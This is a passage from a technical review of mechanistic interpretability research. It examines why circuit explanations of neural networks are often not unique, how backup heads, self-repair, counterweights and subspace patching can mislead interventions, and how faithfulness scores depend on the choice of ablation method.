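Méloux and colleagues repeated the search with hidden layers of two to five neurons. The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first strategy, and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first one. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one minimal mapping. The circuit counts are lower bounds, because the search covered only circuits that leave out more than 30% of the network. Some growth is inevitable, because a larger network has more spare neurons that can be added to a circuit, so the medians don't show how fast the number of real disagreements grows.

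Networks trained to compute more logic gates at once had fewer explanations, up to four gates. Beyond four, the number of explanations did not change significantly.

They also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s in the MNIST dataset. The full network was too big to search, so they searched only its last few layers, which have three neurons each before the single output, and found 3,209 valid circuits. Each of these, combined with all the earlier layers, is a valid circuit for the full network, so the full network has at least that many.

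### Nearly separate circuits in GPT-2

Researchers can't list every circuit in a language model, but they can search for different ones. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this for GPT-2 in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* by penalising the reuse of connections the search had already chosen. They set every connection outside the circuit to zero, which is a harsher test than using average activations.

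On IOI, they found two circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 connections that both scored the right name above the wrong one on every prompt. The circuits shared only 96 connections (4.1% of all the connections in either circuit), about twice as many as two random sets of the same sizes would share. Pairs of circuits for eight other tasks overlapped by 5% to 11%.

Chen and colleagues conclude that several mechanisms for the same task are active in the model during normal operation, but their experiments show only that many subsets of the model are sufficient for the task. The difference matters for their smallest circuit, which has just three connections: from the input to the first MLP, from that MLP to one attention head in layer 10, and from that head to the output. This circuit scores the right name above the wrong one on 86.7% of prompts. Yet in Wang and colleagues' analysis, the head belongs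 to the group that makes the right answer less likely.

A probable explanation is that the three-connection circuit cuts the head off from the information that directs its attention. The head then attends equally to every word and lowers a name's score each time the name appears. "John" appears twice, so its score falls further and "Mary" ends up with the higher score. If so, the circuit solves the task by a method that the ablation created and the intact model does not use.

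Requiring a circuit to match more of the model's output also rules out some of the alternatives. Using another search method, Chen and colleagues found IOI circuits that overlapped by as little as 6.4% when the search scored circuits only on the right answer. The lowest overlap was 34% when circuits had to match the model's whole next-token distribution.

The number of alternatives may also depend on the model's confidence. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests every subset of the neuron groups that explanations report, in pretrained models from three families. Alternative groups were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low, and less common when it was high.

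### Different circuits, one mechanism

Circuits with different connections may still do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this with a copying task. The prompt contains a sequence such as A B C D, then some unrelated words, then A B C, and the model must predict D. They varied only how common the words were in the model's training data, using four frequency bands and a mixed control. For each of these five conditions, they ran a circuit search three times on each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

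Circuits from different bands overlapped by 76% on average in the smallest model but only 37% in the largest. Circuits from repeated searches on the same band had average overlaps only one to three percentage points higher, so the differences between bands may not reflect separate mechanisms for common and rare words.

To test what the differences do, Bayat Makou and colleagues took the connections found in all five conditions, added those found in only one band, and measured how much accuracy improved. The added connections helped the other conditions 81% to 97% as much as their own band, whereas specialised connections should help mainly with their own. In every model except the smallest, keeping only the connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy.

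A test that finds no difference is convincing only if it would have detected a real one. To check this, the researchers trained small transformers on a task with two rules. With one cue, the model should copy an answer from the prompt. With another, it should ignore the prompt and use a memorised table. In six of these models, separate ablations confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and using the table depended on MLPs. The connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. This is an excellent control, though a small model with two trained-in rules is an easier case than a pretrained one.

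Another test is less informative. Bayat Makou and colleagues replaced the residual stream at the last token with its value from a prompt in another frequency band, and the output followed the replacement at least 94% of the time in all but the smallest model. But the swap worked best late in the network, at layer 11 of 12 in Pythia-160m and 23 of 24 in Pythia-410m. By then, the residual stream probably already contains the answer, so the swap would succeed however the model had computed it.

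The transfer results are good evidence that word frequency does not change how these models copy. A smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement gave similar results. Neither result shows that circuits are always functionally interchangeable. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varies seven choices that researchers make during an analysis, and the resulting circuits are not.

### Several mechanisms in one circuit

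The opposite mistake is also possible, because a single circuit may combine several mechanisms. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) deliberately created this situation by mixing two tasks, addition and entity binding, in one dataset. In entity binding, the model reads which object is in which box and must name the object in a given box. The table shows normalised faithfulness scores for circuits in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

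| Dataset used to find the circuit | Score on addition | Score on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The addition and entity-binding circuits don't work on each other's tasks, but the mixed circuit does at least as well on each task as the circuit specialised for it. Of the mixed circuit's connections, 28% appear in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit and 55% only in the entity-binding circuit. A researcher who saw only the mixed circuit's high scores on both tasks might look for a single algorithm, although the circuit uses two.

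A dataset for one task could contain a mixture similar to that of addition and entity binding, but harder to notice. Rai and colleagues therefore wrote 32 variants of four tasks, such as IOI with three people instead of two. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on related variants, for 136 pairs across three models.

| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
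|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **43** | **86** | **7** |

The 86 one-way cases are ambiguous, as Rai and colleagues acknowledge, because one variant may use the same mechanism as the other plus some extra steps. In Llama, for example, a circuit for adding three numbers also worked for adding two, but the circuit for adding two did not work for adding three. The clearest evidence for different mechanisms comes from the seven pairs where neither circuit transferred.

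Sequence completion is the same kind of task as the copying task that Bayat Makou and colleagues studied, and all nine sequence-completion pairs transferred in both directions. So the two studies agree on this kind of task. A model may use one mechanism for copying and several for IOI, so researchers have to test for this in each task.

Rai and colleagues propose grouping prompts by which connections matter most for each, then finding a separate circuit for every group. In the seven clearest cases, the grouping largely separated the two variants, although the method was not given the variant of each prompt. The resulting circuits clearly specialised in different variants in four of those cases, compared with two when prompts were grouped at random. On the other pairs of variants, the method did not consistently do better than random grouping, so its groups are best treated as hypotheses to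 test.

### Which rivals can a tie-breaker exclude?

**Sparsity**, or preferring the smallest circuit, excludes circuits with idle parts. It doesn't distinguish between circuits of the same size, and it can exclude the correct one. In the network with two copies of its input, the circuits containing only $A$ or only $B$ tie for smallest. Both are smaller than the circuit containing both nodes, but only that larger circuit describes the intact network.

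Even finding the smallest circuit is difficult. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a circuit of three components that fails if any one of them is removed, yet works if only the first is kept. A search that removes one component at a time would stop at three and miss the one-component circuit. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that one extra node is a good reason to dismiss an entirely different explanation, and in their experiments sparsity did not narrow the candidates to one explanation.

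Training a network on more tasks reduces the number of explanations that fit, probably because the network has less spare capacity. But it also produces a different network, so it can't help a researcher choose between explanations of an existing one. Results such as the falling counts for up to four gates suggest that some networks have fewer competing explanations, but they don't show which one is right.

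**Stricter causal abstraction** is more promising. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for all the network's internal states and to give a causal justification for whatever it leaves out. In the two-copy network, we can set $A$ to 1 when the input is 0. The intact network then outputs 1, but the circuit containing only $B$ still outputs 0, so we can reject it. Setting $B$ to 1 instead rules out the circuit containing only $A$. Only the circuit with both nodes passes, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* concludes.

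Similarly, patching neuron 2a would rule out at least one of the two XOR readings. The stricter standard would also combine some competing explanations. In that XOR network, some of the perfect mappings place OR in one first-layer neuron and others place it in a different one, so an explanation that had to cover every neuron would need to include both.

The requirement to cover everything matters because all 159 mappings in the main example had already passed the usual patching test on the neurons they include. No intervention can separate explanations that differ only in labels or coordinates, but those explanations make the same predictions anyway. The standard also excludes fewer explanations when researchers have more freedom in how they translate activations into the algorithm's variables.

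**Tests of interpretive equivalence** check whether two models use the same algorithm without first identifying it. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) make variants of each model by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave the algorithm unchanged. They then measure how often a model's activations are closer to those of its own variants than to those of the other model, allowing for linear changes of coordinates. The score is 0 if its own variants are always closer and 1 if they are closer only half the time, in which case the test can't distinguish the models.

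Sun and Toneva checked this on six hand-written algorithms that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms sort the list and two count duplicates. Models in the sorting group scored an average of 0.43 with one another and 0.01 with models in the counting group. On IOI, the average scores were 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, and 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier findings that the two families use different circuits. But the families also differ in training data and architecture, which could make their activations differ even if they used the same algorithm.

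The test can count against a claim that two models work the same way, but only if the researcher has found their circuits correctly. A mistake in finding the circuits would produce variants that do not preserve the algorithm. The test is much less useful for choosing between two explanations of one network. A researcher could build a separate model for each explanation and see which is closer to the original, but under Sun and Toneva's definitions, one network can implement both.

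## When does an intervention's effect on the output mislead?

Interventions can distinguish between explanations that fit the same recordings. Suppose two internal values, $a$ and $b$, are both 1 whenever a model answers "Mary" and both 0 whenever it answers "John". No set of recordings can show which one the answer depends on, because the two values never differ. A researcher can set $a$ to 0 and hold $b$ at 1, a state that no prompt produces. If the answer changes to "John", it depends on $a$. If it stays at "Mary", $a$ may still play a part in the intact network, because setting it to 0 may change how the other components behave.

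### Parts that can replace each other

The earlier two-copy network outputs 1 if either $A$ or $B$ is 1. With an input of 1, removing only one of them does not change the output. A researcher who tests each part separately will discard both, although removing them together reduces the output to 0. A search that leaves each discarded part out while testing the next will keep whichever of the two it tests last.

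Wang and colleagues found redundant heads in GPT-2 small, called Backup Name Mover Heads, that appear to do little to move the right name to the output until the Name Mover Heads are removed, and then take over. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing the three Name Mover Heads changed the logit difference between the two names by only 0.28, from an original 2.57. Removing them along with the eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as expected from the heads' individual effects.

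Gong and colleagues also proved that, in the intact model, a perfectly idle backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activation, the same derivative and no effect when removed. Their method therefore measures the effect of removing each head both with and without the Name Mover Heads present, and ranks heads by how much larger the effect is without them.

This ranking placed a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best method that used only the intact model. When Gong and colleagues instead removed other sets of three heads, chosen so that removing them did similar damage at similar depths, the figure fell to about 40%, so the backups respond to the loss of the Name Mover Heads in particular. They also removed the Name Mover Heads while holding the top-ranked heads at their normal outputs. The logit difference dropped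 sharply, which is good evidence that the top-ranked heads compensate for the loss.

The ranking is less useful as a list of backups than you might expect from the 94%. Only 8 of the 141 candidate heads are documented backups, and the average precision was 0.557, so many other heads also rank near the top. The researcher also has to know which heads to remove before looking for backups, so the method can find what backs up a known mechanism, but not two redundant parts that are both unknown.

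### Parts that cancel

Now suppose one part adds 2 to the logit difference and another subtracts 2. Their effects cancel, like those of the two heads that write opposite vectors, so joint ablation misses them, although it detected the redundant parts. Ablating them separately works, because the logit difference falls by 2 without the first part and rises by 2 without the second. The same problem arises when a researcher ablates a whole layer that contains parts with opposite effects.

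Wang and colleagues used path patching to separate the opposing effects of attention heads in GPT-2 small. They replaced a head's output only on its direct route to the logits and kept the other heads' original activations. Patching any of the three Name Mover Heads lowered the logit difference, while patching either of two Negative Name Mover Heads raised it. Removing all five heads together would show only their net effect.

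Averaging over prompts can hide a part's effect in the same way. If a part adds 2 to the output on half the prompts and subtracts 2 on the other half, its average effect is zero even though it changes the output on every prompt. Researchers can avoid this by looking at the results for individual prompts, or at least by reporting the average size of the effect regardless of sign.

### Parts that restore the output

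Suppose a component adds 1.0 to the right answer's logit. Its *direct effect* is the change in that logit when we remove the component and hold everything else at its original value, here a fall of 1.0. Its *total effect* is the change when later components can respond to the removal. If they restore 0.7, the logit falls by only 0.3, which is what ordinary ablation measures. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) defines self-repair as the total effect minus the direct effect, here −0.3 − (−1.0) = 0.7.

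At least two mechanisms can produce these numbers. The later part may be a backup, which does nothing in the intact network and adds 0.7 when the first part is ablated. Or it may be an eraser, which subtracts 70% of whatever the first part adds and so subtracts nothing after the ablation. The table shows how the output changes in each case so far.

| | Remove the first part | Remove the second part | Remove both |
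|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant parts (either gives an output of 1) | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Cancelling parts (+2 and −2) | −2 | +2 | 0 |
| Main part and backup | −0.3 | 0 | −1.0 |
| Main part and eraser | −0.3 | +0.7 | −0.3 |

If the second part is a backup, the effect of 0.3 badly understates what the main part does in the intact network, where it supplies the whole output of 1.0. If the second part is an eraser, the intact output is only 0.3, so 0.3 is a fair measure of the main part's net contribution. Removing the main part alone can't distinguish the two cases, but removing the second part can, as can recording the second part's direct contribution in the intact network, which is 0 for the backup and −0.7 for the eraser.

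#### Evidence from language models

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found both mechanisms in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family by removing one layer at a time on 1,209 factual prompts. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. They had expected it to be at least as large, since removing a layer might also break later ones. When they removed an attention layer, a later attention layer sometimes contributed more (the "Hydra effect"), and late MLPs that normally lower the top answer's logit lowered it less. At middle layers, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

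Wang and colleagues suggested that backups might come from dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network. Chinchilla was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation.

Rushing and Nanda extended the work to single heads and ordinary text, in several families of models. They found self-repair in many later heads. It was incomplete on average, but it varied enormously from token to token, and an average over a million tokens hides most of that variation. Sometimes self-repair exceeded the head's direct effect, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

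Part of the repair did not come from later heads or MLPs at all. The final normalisation divides the residual stream by a scale factor $S$, and removing a head usually makes the stream, and therefore $S$, smaller. If $S'$ is the new factor, the change in the right answer's logit is

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta DE$$

where $\Delta DE$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose the logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The change is then 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31 instead of −0.5, although no other component has reacted. Rushing and Nanda estimate very roughly that normalisation makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect. Freezing the scale factor during the ablation removes this contribution.

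They are not very concerned about self-repair when finding circuits, because a few components usually matter far more than the rest and still stand out when the metric understates their importance. But self-repair can compensate for some components more than others, which can put those near the cut-off on the wrong side of it.

#### Backups or counterweights?

Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair has a single explanation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that it does. They propose that many apparent backups are counterweights, components that already oppose a signal in the intact model and stop opposing it when the signal disappears.

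A single ablation can't test this, because it shows only the model before and after. Ahmad and colleagues therefore reduced the signal gradually. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the preference for the right verdict. They set these neurons to various levels $\lambda$, where 1 is the normal value, −1 is the value from a matching statement with the opposite answer, and 0 is halfway between. They then measured how much each later component supported the verdict.

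If a backup switches on when the signal fails, its contribution should stay flat and then rise, whereas a counterweight's contribution should follow a straight line. Suppose a counterweight contributes $0.5 - 1.5\lambda$, where $\lambda$ goes from 1 in the intact model to −1 when the signal is reversed. Its contribution is then −1 in the intact model, 0.5 at the halfway point and 2 when the signal is reversed. A researcher who saw only the first two numbers might think the component had switched on as a backup, although it responded to the signal in the same way throughout.

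Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 directions, mostly single neurons, plus some combinations read from the weights. Of these, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those 68 were counterweights, meaning their slope was negative. Lines fitted at three levels predicted the contributions at two levels in between reasonably well, with an $R^2$ of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked.

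These results are good evidence that much apparent recruitment is the release of existing opposition, but not that all of it is. Ahmad and colleagues chose directions that write words for truth or falsehood, so the proportion of counterweights may be very different elsewhere in the network. Their other test was on IOI in GPT-2 small, where seven of the ten heads they could reach fitted the pattern, all as counterweights.

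If the documented IOI backups work like this, "dormant" is the wrong word for them. In Gong and colleagues' own results, a score based only on the intact model ranked backups above other heads 66.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, which is some evidence that the backups aren't dormant. A counterweight belongs in the circuit because it affects the intact model's output, but a truly idle backup matters only if the circuit is supposed to explain what happens after damage.

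### A direction that switches the output without carrying the signal

Interventions can also give a component too much credit. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda construct a small network that copies its input $x$ to its output:

$$h = (x, 0, x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3$$

The third hidden value, $h_3$, equals $x$ and passes it to the output. The first also equals $x$ but has no path to the output. The second has a path but is always 0.

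Researchers often patch only one direction of an activation, because models tend to store information in directions that cut across individual neurons. Patching along a direction $v$ of length 1 replaces the part of $h$ that lies along $v$ and leaves the rest alone:

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + (v\cdot h' - v\cdot h)\,v$$

Suppose we patch along $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ from a run on input 5 into a run on input 1. The original activations are $h' = (5, 0, 5)$ and $h = (1, 0, 1)$. Their difference along $v$ is $4/\sqrt{2}$, so the patch adds (2, 2, 0) to $h$ and gives (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the input had been 5. The same happens for any other pair of inputs, so this direction would get a perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) even though it doesn't include $h_3$.

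The patch takes a difference from $h_1$ and writes half of it into $h_2$. Patching each part alone reveals the problem. Patching $h_1$ gives (5, 0, 1) and patching $h_2$ gives (1, 0, 1), and the output stays at 1 in both cases. Patching $h_3$ alone gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5. The original patch also sets $h_2$ to 2, which is another warning sign because no input can produce that value.

#### The same effect in GPT-2 small

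Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in the IOI circuit. The S-Inhibition Heads send the Name Mover Heads information about whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause. An MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups and, according to Wang and colleagues' analysis, contributes little to the task. Makelov and colleagues trained one direction in this MLP's hidden activations and another in the residual stream after layer 8, so that patching along either would reverse the position information.

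The MLP has 3,072 hidden neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activations can't affect anything later. The researchers split the trained direction into a part that can affect the output and a part that can't. For the residual stream, they counted a direction as connected if it can affect where the three Name Mover Heads attend. The table shows how much each patch reduced the logit difference. At 100%, the right and wrong names have equal logits, and above 100% the wrong name's logit is higher.

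| What they patched | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Its connected part alone | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Its disconnected part alone | 0% | 13.9% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The residual-stream direction passes these checks, since removing the part with no path to the output changes the result little, as does patching the whole stream. Removing the disconnected part of the MLP direction eliminates most of its effect, and patching the whole MLP slightly increases the preference for the right name. Makelov and colleagues also found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, and that direction's effect can't be evidence of anything the MLP has learned.

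One recommendation is to look for directions in the residual stream, because everything that earlier layers contribute at a position has to pass through it. Information can bypass an MLP more easily, and patching an MLP can add a second route alongside the one the model normally uses.

They found the same pattern for facts in GPT-2 XL, where patching one direction in an MLP could change the model's answer for the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Rome. This helps explain why researchers had earlier been able to edit a fact by changing the weights of a layer that did not seem to store it. A successful edit at a layer is therefore poor evidence that the fact is stored there.

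#### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". In their view, such directions are simply facts about how networks represent information. The toy network can be rewritten to support this view:

$$y = (h_1 + h_2) - (h_1 - h_2) + h_3 = x - x + x$$

Patching along $(1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$ changes only the first bracket, giving $x' - x + x = x'$. On this reading, the first two hidden values contain two real copies of the signal that normally cancel, like the parts that contributed +2 and −2. Makelov and colleagues accept that this is possible but think it unlikely in real models. They argue that almost any MLP between two communicating components will contain such a direction, and that it would be strange if all those MLPs held signals that cancel almost perfectly.

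Wu and colleagues also criticize the check itself. In the toy network, it would reject the $h_3$ direction, the one direction that everyone agrees is right. The connected part of that direction is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with that part alone, without rescaling it, raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, which is 20% of the full effect.

The check fails in this toy network, though its result depends on the scaling. The same calculation gives 40% for the suspicious direction, $(1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$, which is higher than for $h_3$. Wu and colleagues expect rescaling the connected parts to length 1 to make the result worse for $h_3$, but it restores the full effect for both directions. This network has a single output, so it has only one connected direction, (0, 2, 1), and any patch along it at full length sets the output. The MLP has 768 connected dimensions, so the check can distinguish good directions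 from bad ones there.

Wu and colleagues also object to the evidence from real models. Patching the MLP direction reduced the logit difference by 46.7% but changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time, which they regard as a failure to find anything. They note that a drop in probability from 50.5% to 50.25% would also count as reducing the logit difference by about half. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components contribute to the task, so one that consistently moves the model's preference halfway is still important. Wu and colleagues also object that each direction in the fact experiment was trained and tested on a single pair of facts, so training may only have found a direction that produces one particular answer.

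Wu and colleagues successfully defend the claim that these directions have real causal effects, and they show that a disconnected part doesn't by itself disqualify a direction. Their reply also supports using trained directions that reach a high IIA on new examples. Their own direction in the residual stream reached about 70%. But they conclude that the intact GPT-2 small does not use the layer-8 MLP to pass on name positions, since their IIA for the MLP was only 4%.

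Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, say that activation patching assumes, among other things, that there are no dormant parallel circuits. They argue that researchers should state such assumptions openly, but none of the ten interpretability papers they examined had a section stating them.

### Replacement components that compute differently

Some researchers study a substitute for part of the network. *Circuit Tracing*, from the AI company Anthropic, describes a "replacement model" in which more interpretable components called transcoders stand in for the MLPs. A transcoder is trained to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input, using as few active features as possible. If it matches the MLP's outputs but computes them differently, an intervention on one of its features shows how the transcoder works but doesn't show how the MLP works.

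*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) gives an example. The original network computes the absolute value of each number in a list, using two neurons per number, since $|x| = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$. A transcoder trained on random lists learns essentially the same neurons. When Olah made the list (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …) 5% of the training data, the transcoder developed a feature that recognises this list and outputs it whole. The original network has no such feature, but training favours it because it replaces three active features with one.

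The two computations agree on the training example but respond differently to small changes around it. Suppose the memorised feature outputs $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2)$ in each of the first three places. For the repeated list, this gives the correct values, (1, 1, 1). If we lower the first number to 0.9, the original network's output starts with (0.9, 1, 1), but the memorised feature gives (0.9, 0.9, 0.9).

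Olah therefore tried penalising the transcoder when its derivatives differed from the original's. This removed the memorised feature, though some other features remained slightly distorted. The penalty may not work as well in a real model. A transcoder can learn to manipulate its derivatives, and Olah expects a model that stores many features across shared neurons to have derivatives that a good transcoder should not copy exactly. Olah presents all this as preliminary and asks readers to have low confidence in it.

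Cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to several later layers at once, can also mislead by replacing a computation of several steps with a sum of one-step computations that gives the same behaviour. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this in a toy model with a known mechanism. For example, suppose the original network first computes $m$, which is 1 if inputs $a$ and $b$ are both 1, and then outputs 1 if $m$ and $c$ are both 1. A single feature, $\text{ReLU}(a + b + c - 2)$, gives the right output for all eight combinations of inputs without using $m$.

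The replacement matches the original network on all eight possible inputs, so testing inputs won't reveal this difference, but intervening on the original will. With $a = 0$ and $b = c = 1$, both versions output 0. Setting $m$ to 1 then changes the original's output to 1, which the one-step circuit can't explain.

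## Do faithfulness scores pick the better circuit?

Researchers with several candidate circuits usually keep the one with the best faithfulness score. To compute that score, they ablate everything outside the circuit, which also changes the inputs that the circuit's parts receive. Geng and colleagues call this *context distortion*. In self-repair, for example, a part behaves differently because others are missing.

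Suppose component P adds $2\,\text{ReLU}(s + b - 1)$ to the logit difference, where $s$ depends on the prompt and another component supplies $b$, which is always 1. Component R adds $s$. On a prompt with $s = 1$, P adds 2 and R adds 1, so the intact network's logit difference is 3. Circuit C keeps P and circuit D keeps R, but neither includes the component that supplies $b$.

If we ablate by resampling from a prompt with $s = 0$, $b$ is still 1, because it is 1 on every prompt. Circuit C then gives a logit difference of 2 and circuit D gives 1, so C looks better. If we ablate with zeros instead, $b$ becomes 0 and P outputs nothing. C then gives 0 and D still gives 1, so D looks better.

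### How the ablation method changes the score

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) argued that researchers should compare circuits by faithfulness rather than overlap. It found circuits that shared most of their components with previously published ones but were less faithful. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) showed that faithfulness scores depend heavily on how researchers measure them.

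They list six choices that an ablation experiment has to make:

- how finely to divide the network (for example, into whole heads or single neurons)
- whether to ablate components, connections or whole paths
- what to replace the activations with
- whether to ablate at every token position
- whether to destroy the signal in a clean run or restore it in a corrupted one
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else.

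No two of the seven earlier studies they reviewed had made the same six choices.

Miller and colleagues then rescored Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit, whose published score was 87%. Ablating connections instead of whole heads raised the score substantially. With average activations and the token positions the circuit specifies, the median was well over 100%. The circuit was a claim about particular connections at particular positions, so this awkward result came from the most direct test of it. Ablating at every position lowered the score, and some combinations of settings gave scores below zero.

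The score even depends on whether we average before or after dividing. Suppose the intact model's logit differences on three prompts are 4, 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3, 3 and 1. If we average first and then divide, as Wang and colleagues did, the score is 7 / 8.1, or 86%. If we divide first, the three scores are 75%, 75% and 1,000%, which average 383%. In the real data, the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts, and a few prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent.

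Some of this sensitivity is legitimate, because different ablations remove different information. Miller and colleagues demonstrate this with Tracr, a tool that compiles a program into a transformer's weights, so the algorithm is known. One program calculates the proportion of characters so far that are "x". It uses a connection that carries only each token's position, which is the same for every prompt. The circuit has to include this connection under zero ablation, which destroys the position information, but can leave it out under resampling, which keeps that information intact.

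An earlier evaluation tested search methods that use resampling but counted such connections as part of the correct circuit, so the methods appeared to miss part of it. When Miller and colleagues compared the methods' results with the correct circuit for resampling, all three recovered it perfectly.

For IOI, they suggest zero ablation for researchers who want the circuit to include the parts that determine that a name should come next, and replacing activations with their averages for those who only want to know how the model chooses between names. This is sensible, but it doesn't justify a score that depends on the order of averaging.

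### Comparing circuits of the same size

If changing the ablation shifted every circuit's score by the same amount, researchers could still use the scores to choose between circuits. To test whether they can, Geng and colleagues compared pairs of equally sized circuits, since a larger circuit might do better just by keeping more of the network.

Each circuit gets two scores. The first, $F$, is the usual faithfulness score, here the negative of the average KL divergence from the intact model on 100 validation prompts. The other, $Q$, is answer agreement on 100 different prompts, always with resampling. (For Greater-Than, where the model must complete a date range with a later year, $Q$ is the share of completions that are later.) If $B$ is the circuit with the higher $Q$ and $W$ is the other, the pair is *misranked* when

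$$Q(B) > Q(W) \quad\text{but}\quad F(W) > F(B).$$

Geng and colleagues first swapped components of published circuits for others, changing anywhere from a single component to 75% of the circuit. The table shows the percentage of pairs of edited circuits that $F$ misranked for each ablation used to compute it.

| Task | Resampling | Average activations | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
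| Greater-Than | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Python docstrings | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Acronyms | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |

A coin toss would misrank about half the pairs, so with zero ablation the score was useless for choosing between Greater-Than circuits. In the misranked pairs, the circuit that $F$ ranked higher was worse by a large margin, averaging 25.5 percentage points of $Q$.

No ablation is best for every metric. Geng and colleagues compared the published IOI circuit with 180 edited versions. Under zero ablation, KL divergence misranked 7 pairs and logit difference misranked 142. With average activations in place of zeros, KL divergence misranked 61 and logit difference misranked 9.

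#### Circuits from automated searches

Edited circuits are artificial, so Geng and colleagues also compared circuits that four search methods had found. ACDC tries removing each connection in turn and keeps it if the output changes by more than a set threshold. EAP estimates every connection's effect from gradients, and EAP-IG improves the estimate by averaging gradients over several intermediate points. Edge-SP trains a mask that selects which connections to keep. Each method ran 30 times per task, with different random seeds.

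On the four tasks in the table, $F$ with resampling misranked 13.2% of pairs from Edge-SP, 15.9% from EAP, 20.6% from ACDC and 24.4% from EAP-IG. Other metrics did about as badly. Across all four methods, KL divergence misranked 18.0% of pairs, logit difference 16.4% and a similar score based on probabilities 17.6%. For some pairs, all three ranked the worse circuit higher, so agreement between metrics doesn't guarantee a correct ranking.

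Most of these mistakes were small. Each circuit's $Q$ comes from 300 runs (100 prompts with three replacements each), and the median gap in $Q$ for the misranked pairs was 0.67 percentage points, or two runs. Many of these pairs might have had the opposite order on $Q$ with a different set of test prompts. Only 36 of the 959 misranked pairs had a gap of 5 points or more, so under resampling the score is unreliable mainly for choosing between circuits that are almost equally good. The mistakes under zero ablation are much more worrying, because 506 of the 2,192 misranked pairs had a gap of 5 points or more.

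#### Restoring the intact signals

To test whether context distortion causes misranking, Geng and colleagues selected 100 pairs that $F$ had misranked on both sets of prompts, each with a gap of at least 0.5 points. They kept the circuits the same but restored some of the ablated connections to their normal values. If the changed inputs caused the misranking, undoing part of the change should make $F$ rank the better circuit higher.

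It did in 96 of the 100 pairs, including 49 of the 50 that used resampling. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections was enough, typically the ablated inputs to a single component. So an activation from a real prompt can still be the wrong input for a component processing a different prompt.

This is good evidence that the ranking depends on the replaced signals, but the 96% figure probably makes the explanation look stronger than it is. The search tried up to 50 random restorations per pair, and only one had to succeed, though it also had to hold on new prompts. Running the same search on correctly ranked pairs would show how easily restoration reverses a ranking in general. Geng and colleagues also warn that restored signals may give a circuit information it couldn't compute itself, so restoration can't replace the faithfulness score.

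A more basic limit is that $Q$ is also an output-based metric, and it uses ablation, so context distortion affects it too. The study shows that two output-based metrics often disagree about which circuit is better, but it doesn't directly measure which circuit is closer to the model's mechanism. For example, the published docstring circuit agrees with the intact model on only 34% of answers, and the circuits from Edge-SP average 37%. $Q$ can't show whether the published circuit is a poor explanation or resampling disrupts it more.

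### What known circuits add

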